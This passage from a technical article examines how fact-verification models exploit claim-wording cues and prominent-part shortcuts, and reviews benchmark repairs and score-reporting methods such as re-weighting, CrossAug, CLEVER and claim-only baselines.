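Liu and colleagues prove that the two rules always agree if every refuted claim in a benchmark is like the one in the second row, with *c*\* contradicted and all the other parts supported. Scores on such a benchmark therefore can't show which rule a model is using. For a refuted claim, both rules check *c*\*, find that the evidence contradicts it, and reject the claim. For a supported claim, the evidence supports every part, including *c*\*, so both rules accept it.

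A claim-only test can't detect this shortcut, because using the shortcut requires reading the evidence. Pairing each claim with evidence for and against it may not remove the shortcut either. If the two pieces of evidence differ only on the prominent part of the claim, a model that checks only that part gets both items right. This problem is separate from the word-overlap cues described in "Pairing each claim with evidence for and against it", since a model could understand the prominent part perfectly and still ignore the other parts.

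Moving some of the errors to less prominent parts of the refuted claims limits the shortcut's accuracy. If half of a benchmark's claims are supported, and a share *h* of the refuted ones have their error in a less prominent part, the shortcut's accuracy is at most 1 − *h*/2. Moving half of the errors would limit it to 75%.

### Building claims with a less prominent error

To separate the two rules, Liu and colleagues made new false claims. The evidence supports the prominent part of each claim but contradicts another part. They used three scientific benchmarks, taking reports of breast cancer trials from NLI4CT, tables in computer science papers from SciTab, and charts from SciVer.

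For each true claim, GPT-5-mini wrote three layers of notes on the evidence. It listed five facts that a reader could find directly, combined them into three statements about how the facts relate, and combined those statements into three broader interpretations. It then made one of the statements or interpretations false, left the five facts unchanged, and wrote a claim based on the altered version.

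One trial accepted only Japanese women with a certain type of breast cancer and a tumor larger than 2 cm. The new claim correctly gives the cancer type and tumor size, but adds that women are eligible "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". A model that checks only the medical criteria will accept the false claim.

One member of the team checked the new claims and kept 583 of 685, or about 85%. Most of the rejected claims were neither clearly supported nor clearly contradicted by the evidence.

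### How much accuracy fell

Liu and colleagues tested eight commercial models on about 200 supported, 200 ordinary refuted and 200 new refuted claims per benchmark. Every model did worse on the new refuted claims than on the ordinary ones in all three benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for three of the models. The last column, explained below, isn't from their paper.

| Model and benchmark | Supported | Ordinary refuted | New refuted | Implied use of the shortcut |
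|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, NLI4CT | 80.2 | 94.1 | 88.7 | 7% |
| GPT-5.4, SciVer | 55.9 | 92.5 | 87.7 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, NLI4CT | 75.7 | 91.6 | 86.2 | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SciVer | 52.6 | 94.8 | 83.1 | 25% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, NLI4CT | 86.1 | 86.6 | 73.9 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, SciVer | 75.6 | 87.3 | 60.6 | 42% |

Qwen3 32B, an open model, fell from 93.6% to 73.4% on NLI4CT. Smaller Qwen3 models generally did worse on the new claims, and the gap narrowed as the models got larger but did not close.

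With about 200 claims of each kind, the margin of error on a drop is roughly 5 to 9 points. The drops for Gemini on SciVer and Qwen3 on NLI4CT are far larger. GPT-5.4's drop of 5.4 points on NLI4CT is close to the largest that chance could produce, and its drop on SciTab is only 2 points.

None of these models always used the shortcut. A model that did would reject new refuted claims about as often as supported ones, because the evidence supports the prominent part of both. Gemini wrongly rejected 24% of the supported claims on SciVer, but it rejected 61% of the new refuted claims.

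This comparison gives a rough estimate of how often a model uses the shortcut. Let *P*, *N* and *A* be its accuracy on supported, ordinary refuted and new refuted claims. Suppose it uses the shortcut on a share *m* of the new claims and handles the rest as well as ordinary refuted claims. Then *A* = *m*(1 − *P*) + (1 − *m*)*N*, which gives:

*m* = (*N* − *A*) / (*N* + *P* − 1)

The last column of the table contains these values. They assume that the shortcut explains the whole drop, so they are probably too high.

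### Giving the model intermediate steps

Liu and colleagues then tried to find out why the models accepted the new claims. A model may have overlooked the relevant facts, or found them but failed to combine them. To tell these apart, they gave models parts of GPT-5-mini's notes along with the evidence.

With only the basic facts, accuracy on the new claims stayed about the same on NLI4CT, rose slightly on SciTab and fell on SciVer. Adding the statements about how the facts relate raised accuracy moderately. With all the notes, including the interpretations, accuracy was close to perfect on NLI4CT and SciTab, but on SciVer it only returned to its starting level. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models could find the facts but couldn't combine them.

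Giving the models the basic facts didn't help, which is good evidence that they hadn't simply overlooked them. The gains from the fuller notes are less informative, because those notes contain the true version of the statement that GPT-5-mini had altered. According to one note in the cancer trial example, only Japanese women are eligible. A model given this note only has to detect that the claim contradicts it.

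That example also requires little combining of facts, because one of the basic facts, the restriction to Japanese women, contradicts the claim by itself. A model that accepts the claim anyway has probably failed to check part of it against the evidence. This fits prominent-part checking better than a general inability to combine facts.

### Asking for stricter checking

If models can check every part of a claim but don't do so by default, a clear instruction should help. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Flash prompts of varying strictness. In the most lenient, they told it to reject a claim only if the evidence contradicted some part of it. In the strictest, they told it to list all the parts and reject the claim if any lacked support.

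Stricter prompts made Gemini reject more of the new refuted claims, but also more of the supported ones. Even with the strictest prompt, it did worse on the new refuted claims than on the ordinary ones. The prompts made it quicker to reject claims, but not much better at telling true claims from false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed about the same trade-off as Gemini did under a strict prompt, so much of the difference between the two models may come from how cautious they are.

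Training Qwen3 8B on claims of the new kind had a similar effect. The model rejected more claims in general but didn't reason better about them.

They also had a language model grade the written reasoning on NLI4CT for how thoroughly it covered each claim. Reasoning that led a model to accept a new refuted claim scored 64 to 71 out of 100, while reasoning that led it to reject one scored 91 to 92. This is consistent with the shortcut, but the grading criteria included whether the verdict followed from the gaps the model had noticed, and that criterion directly penalizes wrong answers. The grades also agreed only moderately with a person's.

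### Other explanations for the drop

Liu and colleagues treat a drop in accuracy on the new claims as a sign of the shortcut, but they prove only that a model using the shortcut would do worse on these claims. A model that checks every part could also do worse if the less prominent parts are harder to check.

Two of their results suggest that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. They rewrote 50 ordinary refuted claims per benchmark in a longer and more formal style, and accuracy barely changed, so length isn't the cause. They also tested supported claims that require combining evidence. Accuracy on these was higher on average than on ordinary supported claims, but it should have been lower if such claims were simply harder. The models accepted claims of this kind more often, whether true or false. The shortcut would explain this, but it could also happen if these claims sound more like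 the evidence.

Wrong labels could explain some of the drop. Only one person checked the new claims, and that person could see how GPT-5-mini had altered each one. One published example uses a table of image-processing models, some of which use a method called TVmax. The altered interpretation is that TVmax models "consistently achieve the highest accuracy across all attention settings". A TVmax model has the best overall score in two of the table's three settings, and the third has no TVmax model. On one natural reading, the table doesn't contradict the statement, and *not enough information* would be a better label.

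The formula for *m* also estimates the share of wrong labels that would explain a drop. If a share *m* of the new claims were actually supported, a model that checked every claim properly would accept them at its usual rate and produce the same scores. For GPT-5.4 on NLI4CT, 7% wrong labels would be enough, which is quite possible when only one person checked them. For Gemini on SciVer, 42% of the labels would have to be wrong. GPT-5.4's results on the same SciVer claims allow for only about 10%, so wrong labels can't account for most of Gemini's drop.

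Ambiguous claims are harder to rule out. If the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a claim, whether a model accepts it depends on how cautious the model is, and neither answer necessarily comes from a shortcut. Liu and colleagues count unsupported claims as ones to reject, but they don't spell this out in their standard prompt.

Differences in caution can't explain why a given model does worse on the new claims than on the ordinary ones, since it receives the same instructions for both. But they make the size of the drop a poor way to compare models, because a model that rejected every claim would have no drop at all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than half of Gemini's drop on SciVer, but it also rejected nearly half of the supported claims. Liu and colleagues likewise attribute the Claude models' smaller drops to general caution rather than better checking.

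Contrastive pairs would give a clearer answer. A builder could keep the claim about the cancer trial and write two otherwise identical versions of the eligibility rules, one restricted to Japanese women and one open to women of any background. A model that checked only the medical criteria would get exactly one of the two right, while a model that checked every part but sometimes made mistakes would still get both right in many pairs. A second person who hadn't seen how the claims were made could label both versions.

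## Using a data set that already contains cues

Many people have to use a benchmark that somebody else built and can't rewrite its claims. They can still change how a model learns from the data, and when they report the model's scores, they can show how much the claims alone could explain.

### Re-weighting the training examples

*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* describes a fix that needs no new data. The fix gives more weight to training examples in which a cue occurs with an unexpected label, such as supported claims that contain "did not".

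Each example *i* gets an extra weight *α*ᵢ, which is never negative, and then counts as 1 + *α*ᵢ examples. For a phrase *w* and a label *c*, the weighted share of the phrase's uses that have the label is:

*b*(*w*, *c*) = [sum of 1 + *α*ᵢ over claims with phrase *w* and label *c*] / [sum of 1 + *α*ᵢ over all claims with phrase *w*]

In the earlier benchmark of 1,000 claims, 150 refuted claims and 15 supported ones contain a negation. If each of those 15 gets an extra weight of 9, it counts as ten examples, and the refuted share of negated claims falls from 91% to 50%.

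A claim contains many phrases, and raising its weight changes the shares for all of them. Schuster and colleagues therefore choose all the weights together, by minimizing:

Σ over *w* of max over *c* of *b*(*w*, *c*) + *λ*‖*α*‖₂

The first part adds up the share of each phrase's most common label, and this sum is lowest when each phrase's labels are equally common. The second part penalizes large weights, and *λ* sets how strongly. The team then trains the model to minimize Σ (1 + *α*ᵢ) *L*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), where *L* is the model's error on one example. The method only changes how much each example counts in training, so it works with any classifier.

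The weights did flatten the cues. The refuted share for "did not" in FEVER's training set fell from 83% to 35%, and the shares for the ten strongest *refuted* bigrams all ended up between 30% and 35%, close to an even split among three labels. The effect on accuracy was smaller:

| Model | FEVER, ordinary training | FEVER, re-weighted | Symmetric items, ordinary training | Symmetric items, re-weighted |
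|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 84.6% | 58.3% | 61.6% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 76.0% | 55.9% | 59.3% |

Schuster and colleagues attribute the losses on FEVER to the cues in its development set. That is plausible, but re-weighting may also make the model somewhat worse, because when 15 claims count as 150, one wrong label among them counts ten times.

After re-weighting, BERT still scored 23 points lower on the symmetric items than on FEVER. Most of the gap must therefore come from something other than the link between single phrases and labels.

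### Adding edited claims together with edited evidence

Lee, Won and colleagues (2021), in *CrossAug*, generate new training items from FEVER's supported claims. One claim is that the film *Little Miss Sunshine* was shot "over 30 days", and its evidence uses the same words. The method has three steps:

1. BART writes a false version of the claim. Here it changes "over 30 days" to "less than 10 days".
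2. A program finds the words that changed, looks for the old ones in the evidence and replaces them there too.
3. The program pairs both claims with both pieces of evidence, which gives two supported items and two refuted ones.

The program skips the second step if BART replaced more than three words, because longer replacements often produced nonsense in the evidence. On average, the method added 58 items for every 100 original ones.

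Lee and colleagues compared it with re-weighting and with product of experts, a method Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had applied to FEVER. During training, product of experts combines the main model's output with that of a claim-only model. If the claim-only model is confident and right, the combined error is small, so the main model learns little from that example. The table shows BERT's average accuracy over five runs.

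| Training | FEVER | Symmetric Test Set | Fool Me Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.2% | 58.8% | 40.8% |
| Re-weighting | 85.6% | 61.9% | 43.8% |
| Product of experts | 86.5% | 65.3% | 46.7% |
| False claims only | 85.7% | 61.0% | 43.1% |
| Edited evidence only | 85.9% | 67.1% | 43.7% |
| Full CrossAug | 85.3% | 68.9% | 44.2% |

The fourth and fifth rows show why flipping can help here, although it did harm when FEVER's builders used it. Adding only false claims repeats what the builders did, since every new claim is refuted, and it gained 2.2 points on the symmetric test. Adding only edited evidence gained 8.3 points. Each new item repeats a supported claim word for word but pairs it with evidence that refutes it, so the model can't get both the original and the new item right from the wording of the claim.

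Using both kinds of edit gained 10.1 points. One likely reason is that edited evidence, when used alone, introduces a new cue. "Took place less than 10 days in Arizona" is ungrammatical, and if such sentences occur only in refuted items, a model can learn to recognize them. In full CrossAug, each edited sentence also supports one claim.

Adding data without contrasting labels, by paraphrasing the claims or swapping in synonyms, changed accuracy on the symmetric test by less than 0.3 points. With CrossAug, BERT needed only 2,427 original items, 1% of the training data, to beat ordinary training on the full set. Product of experts hardly helped with so little data, so CrossAug is the better choice for a small data set.

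CrossAug leaves some cues in place because it starts only from supported claims. FEVER's own refuted claims, including those with "did not", still appear only with the refuted label. Training on VitaminC avoids this problem because its claims already have both supporting and refuting evidence.

Automatic edits to evidence can also produce wrong labels, for example when another sentence in the passage still states the old fact. Lee and colleagues don't report checking their labels by hand. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), three annotators checked 100 pieces of evidence that GPT-4o had edited, and by majority vote 88 had the intended label. Anyone using this method should check a similar sample before training.

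### Subtracting a claim-only model's verdict

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification*, leave the training data alone and correct the verdicts afterwards. Their method, CLEVER, trains one model on claims with evidence and another on claims alone. For each label, it then subtracts the second model's probability from the first's:

corrected score = *p*(label | claim, evidence) − *p*(label | claim)

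In one of their examples, the claim and the evidence list the same states as allowing the electric chair, except that one list includes Idaho and the other Virginia. The model with evidence gave *supported* a probability of 0.89, and the claim-only model gave it 0.98. The corrected scores are −0.09 for *supported* and +0.09 for *refuted*, so the verdict changes to *refuted*, which is correct.

With two labels, this rule chooses whichever label the evidence made more likely, which can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. Suppose the claim-only model gives *refuted* a probability of 0.98, and the model with access to the evidence gives it 0.97 because the evidence plainly refutes the claim. The corrected verdict is *supported*. Xu and colleagues mention a coefficient that controls the size of the correction, and a smaller correction would prevent some of these errors. They also found that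 subtraction can remove useful information when a claim contains no obvious cue.

CLEVER raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric items from 72.1% to 84.7%, while CrossAug reached 78.9%. These scores are higher than Lee's, probably because Xu and colleagues trained without the *not enough information* items. CLEVER also raised accuracy from 78.1% to 90.2% on Hard, the set of FEVER development items that a claim-only model got wrong.

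Both tests favor a method that shifts predictions away from the claim-only verdict. With two labels, reversing that verdict would score 100% on Hard without any evidence. On the symmetric items, reversal could score up to 67%, because the test leaves out the original item in each group of four. CLEVER's 84.7% is well above that limit, so CLEVER must be using the evidence, but some of its 12.6-point gain could come from reversal.

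The main comparison doesn't include the ordinary development set, which would show whether CLEVER turns correct verdicts into wrong ones. The claim-only model was right on 80% of that set, so CLEVER could have done this to many verdicts. Anyone who uses this method should test it on that set too.

### Repairs in use in 2025 and 2026

These methods are still in use. The 2025 survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* lists CrossAug and CLEVER among the defenses against symmetric test items, and *Causal Walk* (2024) develops a related correction for claims that need several pieces of evidence. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) applies product-of-experts training to SNLI.

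Adding edited claims is still common. In *ScienceJudge*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the winning system in a shared task on checking AI-written scientific paragraphs against text, tables and figures. Their training data had 14,818 supported sentences but only 1,568 with errors, so they used a language model to turn supported sentences into false ones. The best model trained with the new sentences scored 0.840 on their development set, compared with 0.812 without them.

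Cai and colleagues changed the sentences but not the evidence, which corresponds to the weaker half of CrossAug. Some of the gain came from better use of evidence. For example, the model learned to reject sentences that cite Figure 5 when the evidence is Figure 4. But Cai and colleagues don't report a claim-only test, so it isn't clear whether the edits also taught the model new cues.

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) change the evidence instead. Their method, REAL, shows a language model each claim twice. The first time, the passage is complete and the model must give the correct label and the relevant sentences. The second time, those sentences are missing and the model must answer "not enough information". Because annotators rarely mark every relevant sentence, three other language models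 search the passage beforehand for any the annotators missed.

Deng and colleagues report that models trained this way depend more on the evidence than models with standard training. However, REAL doesn't break the link between negation and *refuted*. A model could check whether the passage contains relevant sentences and, if it does, choose between *supported* and *refuted* from the wording of the claim. To prevent this, the training data must also include the same claim with evidence that contradicts it.

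### Reporting the claim-only score

Whichever repair a team uses, it should report the claim-only score beside the full score, on the same test items. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* for Claude Opus 4.8, on samples from AVeriTeC and from ClimateCheck, which pairs social media claims about climate with scientific abstracts.

| Input | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
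|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Claim and retrieved evidence | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Claim and annotators' evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

The 87.3% score does not show that the model is good at verifying facts, because it got only four more verdicts right with the evidence than without it. On ClimateCheck, it got only one more right. A report should also state where the evidence came from. In the middle row, poor search results made the model do much worse than it did with no evidence, and a reader who saw only the 38.1% might wrongly blame the model's reasoning.

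Claude's claim-only score, like any prompted model's, probably reflects stored knowledge more than cues. Usmanova and colleagues also trained a simple word-count classifier on the claims to measure cues. It scored 60.2% on ClimateCheck, compared with 34.9% for random guessing. A report on a language model should include claim-only scores from both the model and a trained classifier of this kind.

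Some benchmarks have no training set for a claim-only model. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, solve this problem for questions about images and videos by running five-fold cross-validation within the test set. Every question gets a score from a text-only model that wasn't trained on it.

They also subtract the same model's score without training on the benchmark, which helps separate cues from stored knowledge. On VSI-Bench, whose questions follow templates, training raised the score from 24.7% to 42.7%. On MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, training made almost no difference. The same procedure works for claims if each claim stays in the same fold as its flip.

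### Splitting the score

An overall score can hide a weak result on the items for which a model needs the evidence. In the example with 1,000 claims, the rule "negation means *refuted*" labels 635 correctly and 365 incorrectly. Suppose a claim-only model has learned just this rule, and two models with evidence each label 850 of the 1,000 claims correctly:

| Model | Claim-only model right (635 items) | Claim-only model wrong (365 items) | All items |
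|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 620 (98%) | 230 (63%) | 85% |
| Model B | 540 (85%) | 310 (85%) | 85% |
| Claim-only model | 635 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 63.5% |

Both models would rank the same on a leaderboard, but only model A is far less accurate where the cue gives the wrong answer.

Even without item-level results, a reader can calculate a model's lowest possible accuracy on the items that the claim-only model got wrong. If the model's overall accuracy is *A* and the claim-only accuracy is *C*, this minimum is (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*). For 85% and 63.5%, it is 59%, not much better than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

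### Why the remaining items are a skewed sample

The 365 items are in that group because the cue gives the wrong answer on them, so a model that always follows the cue scores zero there, rather than the 50% it would get on items where the cue is uninformative. Model A's 63% on this group is therefore not a measure of its true ability with the effect of the cue removed.

A simple calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose a model follows the cue on a share *m* of the items in each group, and reads the evidence with accuracy *t* on the rest. Then:

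- its accuracy where the claim-only model is right is *m* + (1 − *m*)*t*;
- its accuracy where the claim-only model is wrong is (1 − *m*)*t*.

The difference between the two group scores is *m*. For model A, *m* is 35% and *t* is 96%, so the model is usually right when it uses the evidence. On a two-label benchmark in which every claim has evidence for and against it, the cue would be right half the time, and the model would score *m*/2 + (1 − *m*)*t*. This equals the average of its two group scores, which is 80% for model A. Compared with that estimate, the overall 85% is too high and the 63% is much too low. The estimate assumes that the evidence is equally hard to read in both groups, so a report should give the two group scores as well as their average.

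The mix of labels can also differ greatly between the groups. The 365 items consist of 350 refuted claims without a negation and 15 supported claims with one. Always answering "refuted" would score 96% on them, better than either model. Xu and colleagues' Hard set is also unbalanced, with 2,638 refuted claims and 679 supported ones. Always answering "refuted" would score 79.5% there, slightly more than BERT's 78.1%. The claim-only model had trained on data in which 71% of the claims were supported, so it mostly erred by accepting false claims. Reporting accuracy separately for each label within each group would reveal this.

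The remaining items are also more likely to be mislabeled. If a claim-only model correctly guesses that a claim is false but an annotator has marked it *supported*, the item counts as one of the model's errors. Researchers should therefore recheck a sample of these items before drawing conclusions from a low score.

Deleting the items that a claim-only model gets right doesn't solve these problems, because the same skewed sample then becomes the whole test. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench with hand-written filters aimed at questions that a model could answer without the video. After filtering, seeing the video improved a trained model's score by 16.7 points, up from 12.4, while removing the same number of questions at random left the gain at 12.4. But the filters removed 86% of one type of question about directions and only 2% of an easier version, so the team released the filtered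 set as a separate benchmark rather than a replacement.

The choice of claim-only model can also affect how other models rank. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examines test sets after a program removed the items that were easy for one language model. Models built on that language model never moved up in the ranking, and the filtered sets could be unfairly hard for them. A split made with a claim-only BERT could likewise put a BERT-based fact-checker at a disadvantage. Making the split with a word-count classifier reduces this risk, and repeating it with a second, unrelated classifier shows whether the ranking depends on the choice of classifier.
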